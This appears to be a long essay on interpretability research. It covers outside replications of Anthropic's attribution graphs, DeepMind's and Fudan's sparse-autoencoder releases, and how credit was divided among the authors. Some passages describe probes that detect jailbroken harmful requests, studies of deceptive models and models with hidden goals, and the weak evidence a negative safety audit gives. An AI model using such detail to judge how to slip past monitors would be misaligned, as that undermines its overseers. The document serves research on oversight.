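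Cunningham's parallel project was a different kind of check. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of his team recalls that both groups seemed pleasantly surprised by the overlap and calls it a form of replication. The two projects' numbers can't be used to confirm each other, because one project studied the residual stream and the other studied the activity of an MLP layer. The projects also weren't entirely independent, since both followed up an earlier Anthropic paper on how models store more concepts than they have neurons. But two teams separately arriving at the same method and getting it to work is better evidence for the general approach than a replication done with the original team's advice.

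### Three programs for the same graphs

Attribution graphs were much harder for one person to replicate because they need graph code, an interface and transcoders for every layer. Several organisations took on parts of this work between March and August 2025, and some built the same part.

Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library circuit-tracer in the Anthropic Fellows programme. They are equal first authors of the paper *circuit-tracer*, with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who were first authors on the two original papers, as coauthors. The library leaves training transcoders to others, because training is expensive and plenty of tools for it already existed. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk until they are needed. This lets it handle models of 14 billion parameters,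 whereas earlier open-source work on attribution graphs had stopped at 2 billion.

EleutherAI independently wrote another library, Attribute, at about the same time. It also wrote clt-training, which trains cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on little hardware. Goodfire wrote its own graph code for internal use. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, put the graphs online so that people could make their own in a web browser. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) presents this as Neuronpedia's first collaboration with Anthropic.

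| Group | What it built | What it took from others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellows | circuit-tracer | Anthropic's display, existing transcoders |
| EleutherAI | Attribute, clt-training | The published method |
| Goodfire | A CLT for GPT-2 Small, code for building and pruning graphs | Anthropic's display |
| Decode Research | Online hosting and an interface for generating graphs | circuit-tracer |
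| Google DeepMind | Faster CLT code for JAX, a programming library | Published techniques for sparse computation |

The groups therefore wrote three separate versions of the graph code but mostly shared the display. Rewriting the graph code was useful because the outside versions should have failed if the published description had left out an essential step, or if the results had depended on something peculiar to Anthropic's private code. They produced sensible graphs. Sharing the display was less risky because the display does not affect the numbers.

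This check has limits. All three programs follow the same algorithm, so they share its assumptions, such as copying the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly, according to Lin (2025) in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. This help made mistakes less likely, but it also makes the successes weaker evidence that an outsider could repeat the work unaided. The groups could have tested the code directly by giving two of the programs the same transcoder and prompt and comparing the graphs, but they did not report such a comparison in their joint account.

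### Checking against a known answer

Goodfire tested the method on a problem researchers already had an answer to. The small model GPT-2 tends to continue the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023 Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had traced this ability to neurons that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later ones. They had not used transcoders or attribution graphs, so a disagreement with their account would be informative.

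Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens and computed a graph for that one prompt. For each of the ten likeliest next tokens, the team took the 16 features with the strongest influence. It then ran about a hundred versions of the prompt with different years and calculated how strongly each feature pushed the model towards each possible answer. For a feature at layer $\ell$ with activity $a$, the push towards token $t$ is

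$$\Big\langle \sum_{i \ge \ell} a\,\mathbf{w}^{\ell \to i},\ \mathbf{u}_t \Big\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{w}^{\ell \to i}$ is what the feature writes to layer $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the direction that makes the model say $t$. Some of the most influential features helped with the task, while others looked useless or harmful.

| When the feature has an effect | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| For nearly any year in the prompt | Numbers above about 12, especially above 60 |
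| Only for years from 6 to 14 | Numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| Only for the year 11 | Numbers around 11 |
| Only for years below 27 | Small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs |
| For odd years | Even numbers |

The last of these features also activates in ordinary text before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites.

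Goodfire's results partly matched those of the 2023 study. Using the CLT, Goodfire found relevant features without that study's laborious experiments, and several of these features promote larger numbers. But the neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the year in the prompt, whereas Goodfire's highest-ranked feature would promote 62 even when that year was 90. Other features look like entries in a lookup table. GPT-2 may combine many crude rules, or the CLT may have broken up one smoother mechanism because its training rewards having few features active at a time. Hanna, Owen Lewis of Goodfire and Ameisen later judged that the features are probably narrow because of the transcoder.

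Goodfire's set-up can't settle this. The team chose its features from a single prompt and acknowledges that averaging over many prompts might have given clearer results. It also did not report switching the features off to see whether the model's answers changed. For some features, the examples from ordinary text and the calculated effects suggested different interpretations. Still, Goodfire's work is the most useful check among the early replications because it compared the graphs with something other than another graph.

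### Who wrote which part of the joint report

In August 2025 the five organisations published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, on Neuronpedia. Its section bylines name 11 of the 18 authors.

| Part | Named authors |
|---|---|
| Overview of interpretability methods | Lindsey, Nanda, Tom McGrath |
| Results from attribution graphs | Hanna, Lewis, Ameisen |
| Transcoder designs and engineering | Stepan Shabalin, Piotrowski, Curt Tigges, Jack Merullo, Gonçalo Paulo |
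| Future directions | Nanda, Lindsey |
| Two appendices on sparse computation | EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, without individual names |

None of the five people credited on the engineering part has a byline on the overview or the future directions, the parts that frame the report, though they may have commented on drafts. Lindsey and Nanda are the only people named on two parts, both about the direction of the field. Nanda, who had done everything himself in 2023, now led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

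The bylines for the overview and the results each combine people from several organisations, which probably helped to keep any one organisation from judging its own work alone. But each byline also includes a lead author of the original papers. Lindsey, Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall had all co-written those papers, so four of the 18 authors were reporting on replications of their own research. Hanna was in a similar position when the results part compared Goodfire's features with his neurons from 2023. All five knew the subject unusually well and had a stake in the answer. Compared with an independent audit, the report is therefore better evidence of what the groups agreed on but worse evidence of whether they were right.

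Seven authors have no section byline. Four of them, Connor Watts, Liv Gorton, Elana Simon and Max Loeffler, are credited on Goodfire's replication. A fifth, Johnny Lin, writes Neuronpedia's blog. Watts is still marked as a core contributor, while Paulo, who has a section byline, is not. The section bylines omit more than half of the people behind the "greater than" study, one of the report's main results.

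### The joint experiment on transcoders

The engineering part contains the clearest case of organisations sharing labour. According to Lin, four teams divided the work of developing, training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Each team could build a different tool, as long as everyone measured the results in the same way. In Anthropic's case studies, by contrast, people used one common tool to study different behaviours.

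The teams trained their transcoders for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and scored them on 260 selected prompts, the same number Ameisen and colleagues had used. They compared designs with roughly the same number of parameters. Each CLT feature has more weights, so the CLTs had fewer features (32,768) than the per-layer transcoders (131,072).

Their main measure was the *replacement score*. All influence on the output in an attribution graph starts either at the words of the prompt or at the transcoders' errors. The score is the share that comes from the prompt:

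$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{I_{\text{prompt}}}{I_{\text{prompt}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

A score of 1 would mean that features account for the whole path from prompt to answer. When the software prunes a feature from the graph, it adds that feature's contribution to the errors, so that pruning does not make the graph look more complete than it is.

CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with the same number of active features, but Shabalin and his coauthors add that the per-layer versions were "not dramatically worse". This fits Ameisen and colleagues' expectation that the rest of their pipeline would still be useful without a CLT. The comparison is probably the most important result in the report for a group with few graphics cards.

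The replacement score can't show whether CLTs describe the model more faithfully, though. The critics on LessWrong had argued that CLTs reach the right output by skipping steps. A CLT that skipped steps could still have a high replacement score, because the score only compares features with errors and doesn't measure whether the features follow the same steps as the model.

Some designs that needed less compute did less well than the teams had hoped. A *skip transcoder* adds a direct linear path from a layer's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. It reproduced each layer more accurately than an ordinary transcoder, but this did not improve replacement scores on GPT-2. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it had a net advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs had. Because the results differed between the two models, testing only one would have led to a simpler but less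 reliable conclusion about the design.

### A better imitation and a worse graph

The most instructive result came from an attempt to improve a finished transcoder. The researchers put all the transcoders of a skip design into GPT-2 at once, without correcting their errors, and compared the result with the original model. They used the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities departs from another. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the replacement gives it $Q(t)$, the usual form is

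$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers then trained the transcoders further to reduce both this divergence and the error at each layer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance in the layers (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
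| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement became much better at imitating GPT-2, but its graphs became slightly less complete. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which would improve the final prediction without making any single layer more accurate. Shabalin and his coauthors did not establish the cause, but they suggest that they may have put too little weight on the error at each layer, or that a different way of training the transcoders together would work better.

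The result shows that closely imitating the output is a poor substitute for measuring the graph itself. It does not show that such training always harms the graphs, because the drop in the replacement score is small and the team reports it for only one transcoder on one small model. The team did not pursue the idea but published the numbers so that other groups can decide whether to try it. Like the failed experiments in the 2024 dictionary-learning paper, this one is not credited to any individual.

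### What the engineers learned by having less

Outside groups had far less computing power than Anthropic, which led them to question some practices that a better-equipped team could keep, such as shuffling. Anthropic had built a system for shuffling in 2024, and the advice to Nanda in 2023 had a similar purpose. But a group working on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model would have had to store more than 130 terabytes of activations to fully shuffle a billion tokens.

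Shabalin and his coauthors found that training without shuffling had little effect on the finished transcoder, although it made training less stable. EleutherAI's clt-training computes activity during training instead of storing it, and doesn't shuffle it.

EleutherAI also changed how several graphics cards share a CLT. Anthropic had split the features between chips, which required heavy traffic between them. In EleutherAI's version, each card computes a different slice of the output, and the cards exchange only the active features. In a test on four cards, this method used 47.8 percent of the cards' theoretical capacity, compared with 40 percent for a version that split the features. Four cards are a very small system, so the advantage might not hold at Anthropic's scale.

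A group can get a small graph either by training a transcoder with few active features or by pruning more heavily afterwards. After trying many combinations, the teams also recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. This choice affects how much of the model a graph explains, but people who only read finished graphs would have had no reason to compare the options.

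### Which findings held up

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. Their examples cover only some of Anthropic's case studies.

| Anthropic's finding | Outside results in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| A two-step route from Dallas to Austin, plus a shortcut | Both routes in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters |
| Features for the letters and sounds of words | Similar features in small models |
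| Arithmetic with features like a lookup table | Similar features for addition and "greater than" |
| Features shared between languages | A published graph for a French prompt, without an analysis of sharing |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | No result in the joint report |
| Diagnosis, hallucination, refusal, jailbreaks, unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals | No result in the joint report |

The Dallas example has the best support, because it includes interventions. Lin describes results from Neuronpedia, where users could switch supernodes off in the browser. Suppressing the "Texas" features made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" features made it answer "Texas". Adding a "California" feature produced "Sacramento", as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

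The letter features are a less exact match. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", the small models seemed to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as a dedicated feature for the rhyme. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen do not know whether the models really combine these rough clues or whether the transcoder has split a single feature.

The replications did not test the original findings at the original scale, because Haiku's weights are not public and outsiders could not rerun any of its case studies. Outsiders could only look for similar mechanisms in small open models, and even a clear failure there would have proved little about Haiku, which might plan its rhymes even if Gemma 2 does not. The replications therefore tested whether the method works when other researchers use it, but hardly tested the most interesting claims made with it. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen acknowledge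 that the behaviours studied in small models are often less exciting and say that work on larger models was continuing.

Small open models allowed new case studies. Hanna and Mueller studied how a Llama model with 1 billion parameters processes "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause. The graphs contained features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence. When the researchers changed these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

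The replications also exposed a weakness that further use of the same method would not have revealed. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show separate features for particular combinations of numbers and no helix. The outside groups saw the same kind of features as Anthropic, so by the usual standard they replicated the result. But if transcoders break up such shapes, as the joint report suggests, both sets of graphs may have the same fault. Some graphs also had so many error nodes that the researchers could not follow the important paths.

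### The tools since 2025

The people maintaining the tools no longer fit neatly into the original groups. By the time of the joint report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and circuit-tracer had begun to support CLTs. The next large change came in January 2026 with version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that this version works with almost any open language model once a user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. They credit Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin with the release. Fiotto-Kaufman works on NNsight, a separate library that the new version relies on, and Chanin develops Decode Research's library for sparse autoencoders. The release also added dozens of automatic tests, which matter more when people from several projects change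 the same code.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, an outside group, then worked on the largest gap in the original method, its inability to explain attention. The team trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate graphs that include these attention replacements for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The new nodes come with lists of the features that made the model attend to one position from another. The post also announced that circuit-tracer could load a set of transcoders from Meta. Hanna added this support with Zheng Zhao, who had helped train them.

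Neuronpedia has also started hosting newer Anthropic tools. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced a viewer for attention layers, which they had developed with Anthropic, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. In July the site added the Jacobian lens for an open Qwen model, the same month Gurnee and colleagues published the method. People could start using the lens by typing a sentence, whereas in 2023 Nanda had to train an autoencoder before he could look at a single feature.

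Replication may be becoming a one-person job again, with an AI system doing much of the labour. Lin and colleagues describe a project by Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from an online curriculum. His software lets a coding agent such as Claude Code attempt to replicate a paper on a chosen open model and submit the results to a public collection. Using it on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, he produced a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts.

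Such attempts take little effort, so many people could replicate the same paper on different models. That also makes it easier to produce replications that nobody has read closely. Lin and colleagues want to see these results compared with replications done by hand. Until someone does that, it is hard to know how much to trust a successful attempt.

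## What happens when one team trains the dictionaries and others study them?

People who type a sentence into Neuronpedia to get a graph don't need to train transcoders, because others have already trained them. For Gemma 2, circuit-tracer used transcoders that Google DeepMind had released in August 2024, seven months before Anthropic published its attribution-graph papers. DeepMind's researchers could not have designed them for circuit-tracer, so they had to guess what other people would want to study.

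Those transcoders were a small part of the release. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provided sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for nearly every part of two open language models. Most earlier SAEs for modern models covered a single layer, and many were for proprietary models that outsiders could not run.

### What DeepMind trained and what it cost

| Gemma 2 model | Where the SAEs are | Features per SAE |
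|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Three places in each of 26 layers | About 16,000 or 66,000, and up to 1 million at a few layers |
| 9 billion parameters | Three places in each of 42 layers | About 16,000 or 131,000, and up to 1 million at a few layers |
| 27 billion parameters | The residual stream at three of 46 layers | About 131,000 |
| 9 billion parameters, chat version | The residual stream at three of 42 layers | About 16,000 or 131,000 |

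The three places are the attention layer output, the MLP layer output and the residual stream. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. Training took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train its 2020 model GPT-3.

The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of model activity, roughly 22 million gigabytes, so that it could train many SAEs on the same activity. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activity for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as computing it again. Shared servers then read each stretch of data from disk once and passed it to several training runs.

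Few academic groups could have paid to train these dictionaries, which is the best argument for having one team do it. But users then had to accept that team's choices.

### Credit for a release

The contribution statement lists all ten authors. Tom Lieberum led the writing, the evaluations and the work on faster training and data loading. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had developed the JumpReLU design, led the training. Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed the training code with Arthur Conmy's help, building on what was mostly János Kramár's code. Conmy and Rajamanoharan also produced the transcoders and the chat SAEs.

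Some of the other credits are for work that an in-house project hardly needs. Conmy led early access and the publication of the code and weights, with help from Lewis Smith, who also wrote a tutorial. Neel Nanda coordinated the groups involved in the launch. The acknowledgements thank Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges for the demo on Neuronpedia, and outside testers for their feedback. The paper contains no case study, so nobody is credited with one.

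DeepMind could not choose what other people studied, but Nanda wrote a list of 25 open problems for users. They range from how Gemma 2 does addition to whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all. For practical tasks, he asked for comparisons with "fair baselines", meaning simpler methods that somebody has properly tried to make work. That request had consequences for DeepMind itself.

### Choosing for unknown users

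Lieberum and colleagues often dealt with uncertainty by releasing more than one version. They did not know how many features should be active at once, so they trained several versions of each SAE, for a total of over 2,000. They also did not know whether larger dictionaries would be more useful. A larger dictionary reconstructs the model's activity more accurately, but it may use its extra features for common combinations of concepts rather than new concepts. For one layer in each of the two smaller models, they released dictionaries in six sizes so that users could investigate this themselves.

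Other choices left users with no alternative. The training text was mostly English, and the SAEs did worse on Europarl, a multilingual collection, than on any other kind of text the team tested. Someone studying how Gemma 2 handles French would start with a weaker tool than someone studying its mathematics. The team trained transcoders only for the smallest model, so users who wanted graphs of the larger ones had to train their own.

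SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, judging by how much the reconstructions harmed the chat model's predictions. DeepMind therefore trained only a few chat SAEs, a decision that looked safe at the time. It trained these on ordinary pretraining documents formatted as user messages, with no real conversations.

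Users also needed to know how good each SAE was. Lieberum and colleagues mainly reported how accurately each one reconstructs the model's activity and how many features it needs, but warned that there was no agreed, reliable measure of quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, later supported this warning by training SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. SAEs may do better on real models than on this artificial data, but users can't infer from accurate reconstruction that a dictionary contains the right concepts.

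### Llama Scope, without the storage

Two months after Gemma Scope, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a similar set of SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. The group wanted to save other researchers from repeatedly training the same SAEs.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Main release | More than 400 SAEs | 256 SAEs and transcoders |
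| Transcoders | Smallest model only | Every layer |
| Dictionary sizes | About 16,000 to 1 million features | About 33,000 and 131,000 features |
| Versions with different sparsity | Several | One, with about 50 active features |
| Model activity | Stored on disk | Computed during training |
| Contribution statement | Yes | No |

A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activations at one point in Llama take up about 8,000. To avoid storing them all, Zhengfu He and colleagues had the language model fill a temporary buffer. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on the buffer's contents in random order, and when it has used half of them, the language model refills the buffer and the program shuffles it again. When training uses several graphics cards, each holds a complete copy of the language model but only part of the SAE. One Nvidia A100 card is enough to train an SAE for a model of this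 size.

The disadvantage of the cheaper set-up is that the language model has to recompute the same activations for every additional SAE at the same place. Llama Scope trained only two sizes of SAE at each place, so it repeated little computation. It would have repeated much more if it had offered as many levels of sparsity as DeepMind. The set-up therefore suits a group that already knows which SAEs it wants, and it probably helps explain why Llama Scope gives users less choice.

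He and colleagues also tested their SAEs on uses they had not trained them for. The training texts were at most 1,024 tokens long. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the error near the end was 12 percent higher and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55, which most users could probably tolerate. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of Llama's chat version well, except at the last layer.

There is less evidence that the features are interpretable. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 768 features using the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly. The team also checked some by hand and found about 10 percent uninterpretable. Unlike Bricken and colleagues in 2023, the team did not score weaker activations, so the features may look more interpretable than they are.

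### An outside test against simple methods

By early 2025 several groups had reported practical successes with SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists three. In one, researchers used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text), and this worked better than other methods when labelled data was scarce. Each success concerned a single example, and the comparisons with simpler methods varied in quality.

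Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. They trained some probes on SAE features and others on the model's raw activity. They deliberately tested the probes in difficult conditions where they expected readable features to help most, with few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels, or test data of a different kind from the training data.

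The SAE probes occasionally beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, until the researchers achieved similar results with simple methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a repeated pattern in which a promising SAE result disappeared once the researchers had tried hard enough to find a strong competing method. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the negative result more convincing.

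This was not an entirely external check. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who had both worked on Gemma Scope, were two of the five authors.

### DeepMind tests its own dictionaries

In March 2025, the DeepMind team published a progress update on similar tests of its own, with a separate byline for each part. Seven of the update's eight authors had also co-written the Gemma Scope paper, so people who had built the dictionaries were now trying to use them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results informally because they did not think the work would make a good paper.

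| Strand | Named researchers |
|---|---|
| Ways to train SAEs for chat models | Smith, Conmy, McDougall |
| Detecting harmful requests | Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy |
| Finding faults in datasets | Rajamanoharan, Smith, Conmy |
| Scoring features by how often they are active | McDougall |
| Removing features that are active too often | Rajamanoharan, McDougall, Smith |

Lieberum, Kramár, Nanda and Rohin Shah signed the update but have no strand of their own.

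The main test was to detect whether a user's request is harmful, even if the user disguises it with a jailbreak. An ordinary, or *dense*, linear probe gives the activity $\mathbf{x}$ a score

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $c$. A *sparse* probe can use only a small set $S$ of SAE features:

$$s_S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c$$

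Smith and colleagues expected dense probes to outperform sparse ones on familiar data. They thought sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few real concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and ran the final test on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. All the probes used the activity at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat model.

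The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Type of probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single SAE feature | Clearly worse | Below the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
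| Dense probe on the activity as rebuilt by the SAE | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

The team had predicted the opposite. The last row is especially informative because that probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, so too few features cannot explain its losses. If the difference is in AUROC, as it seems to be, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs did worse than the dense probe because of their own earlier decision about chat data. The original chat SAEs had not been trained on the model's answers in conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap. DeepMind's 2024 decision had therefore limited later work, though the dense probe still did better after the team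 corrected it.

The test covers one concept at one layer of one model, and its scores do not show that SAEs also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the dense probe too.

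### Features that are active too often

Callum McDougall's strand was about a weakness in the usual scores for readability. Averaging over all features gives a feature that is active once in a million tokens as much weight as one that is active on every third token, though a user will see the second far more often. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active and $r_i$ is its readability score, weighting by frequency gives

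$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, r_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Very active features were often hard to read, and ordinary JumpReLU training does little to prevent them. The usual penalty depends only on the sum of the $p_i$, so one feature that is active on 40 percent of tokens costs as much as four that are active on 10 percent each. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith tried a penalty that grows faster:

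$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, the new penalty is 2.0 for the single feature and 0.8 for the four together. It removed nearly all the very active features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The team could not tell whether this was a real improvement, because training may have split each unreadable feature into several less active ones.

### The decision to do less

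Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for a while. They planned instead to compare models with each other and to study models trained to be deceptive and models that reason at length before answering. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and thought some further research on their flaws was worthwhile, but they suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

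The team would not have made this decision on the probing result alone. It also considered the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, other groups' failed attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and known faults such as missing concepts. Its main argument was that if SAEs were a great advance, researchers should have had less trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

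That argument is a reasonable basis for setting a team's priorities but a weaker one for judging the method, because researchers may have tried the wrong tasks. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which tasks suit SAEs. They also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

### Other readings of the same result

Sam Marks, who had helped develop the hidden-goal model in Anthropic's 2025 case study, argued that a perfect dictionary could contain every concept in the model and still give no advantage to a probe that uses only a few of them. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He would treat most failures to beat a simple classifier as evidence about the value of interpretability in general.

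Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why the dense probe did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations. The SAE caused that loss, and Marks accepts inaccurate reconstruction as a limitation of SAEs in particular.

Marks suggested a fairer test, in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a biography classifier that wrongly relied on gender. They removed this reliance without needing data that separated gender from the intended concept. But he also noted that deleting gendered words worked well on the same task, so even this example is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared.

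Tom McGrath, later a coauthor of the joint report on attribution graphs, questioned the goal of the tests. He values methods that learn without labelled examples because he thinks only they let researchers discover something new, whereas a probe needs someone to name the concept first. Nanda agreed that finding unexpected things remained promising, but said the team had tested the more ambitious hope that SAEs would divide a model's activity completely into clear concepts. He still regarded the gap as a failure to find the right concept, since people need to detect harmful requests.

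Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair, because the researchers had started with a human idea of harm and the model might use a slightly different one. A dense probe can fit the human labels directly, while an SAE might correctly find the model's own version and score lower as a result. The commenter proposed having both methods predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs reveal how a model works, but DeepMind's test is closer to what a company monitoring its users would need.

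Nanda wrote that his own team at DeepMind also disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved, and Conmy said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

### A second release after the decision

In December 2025, nine months after the update, the same team released a larger set of dictionaries for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is a lower priority but presents the new set as a useful tool for other researchers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) changed several choices that had restricted users of the first set.

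| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma Scope 2, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Three layers of the largest model, with 27 billion parameters | Every layer of all five sizes, up to 27 billion parameters |
| Chat SAEs at three layers of one model, without real conversations | A chat version of every dictionary, finetuned on the models' own answers |
| Transcoders for the smallest model | Transcoders for every layer of every model |
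| No dictionaries spanning several layers | Crosscoders on four layers of every model, and CLTs for the two smallest |
| No penalty aimed at very active features | An added penalty, which eliminated features active on more than 10 percent of tokens |

The second and last changes follow directly from the strands of the March update. A team that uses its own dictionaries evidently finds problems it would otherwise hear about from users.

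The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the number of layers, so DeepMind trained CLTs only for models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. To save time, McDougall and colleagues built them from single-layer dictionaries that were already trained. They picked features from the earliest layers first and skipped similar ones in later layers, so that the CLT would not start with many duplicates. Anyone who wants to trace the 27-billion-parameter model with a CLT still has to train one.

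Google DeepMind also gave users more advice this time. For finding features related to a behaviour, it recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at once. For graphs, it recommends transcoders with a direct linear path, and suggests the smaller dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, when computing time is limited. McDougall and colleagues found that the linear path made graphs more compact on an acronym prompt like Anthropic's. The joint experiment on GPT-2 had found no improvement in replacement scores from such a path, so users of other models should probably not assume it will help.

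The first paper had ten authors and the second had six. McDougall, who had also co-written Anthropic's attribution-graph papers, led the writing of the second paper and could do most of the work because the training code already existed. The contribution statement credits Varma for that code and Smith for the original tutorial, although neither is an author of the second paper.

The list of open problems also changed. It no longer has a heading on improving SAEs, and its section on practical uses grew from four problems to seven, including whether SAEs can reveal a model's hidden goals. Both lists include the question of what finetuning changes inside a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines that question using Gemma Scope 2. The study would have been much harder with the chat SAEs available in 2024, which covered only three layers.

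## Who chose the examples and decided what the results meant?

Google DeepMind released its dictionaries and left other people to decide what to study with them. The Anthropic teams made those decisions themselves, choosing which behaviours to publish, naming the features, merging some of them into supernodes and writing the conclusions. The records contain little about these choices because contribution statements are organised by strand of work, and the teams made most of the choices within a strand.

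| Judgement | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing examples | Credited only to the team | Citro identified the code-error feature, and eight people found the safety-relevant ones | No separate heading |
| Naming features | Jermyn, for the random sample | Turner performed the check on labels | No separate heading |
| Merging features | Not part of the method | Not part of the method | No separate heading |
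| Drawing conclusions | Olah, Batson and Jermyn drafted the main text | Olah wrote the introduction and discussion | Writing shares a heading with infrastructure and review |

### Which behaviours to publish

Lindsey and colleagues call their ten cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They published successes from the prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely. They give neither the number of prompts nor the standard for "satisfying", and another researcher might have counted a different share.

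How much the choice of examples matters depends on the claim. Lindsey and colleagues mostly offer their cases as existence proofs, which require only one good example, however many others the team discarded.

Selection matters most for safety audits, where the people who rely on the method need to know how often it misses something. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if researchers looked for a dangerous mechanism and found nothing, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that the method would reveal it in a quarter of those models and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is

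$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 0.077$$

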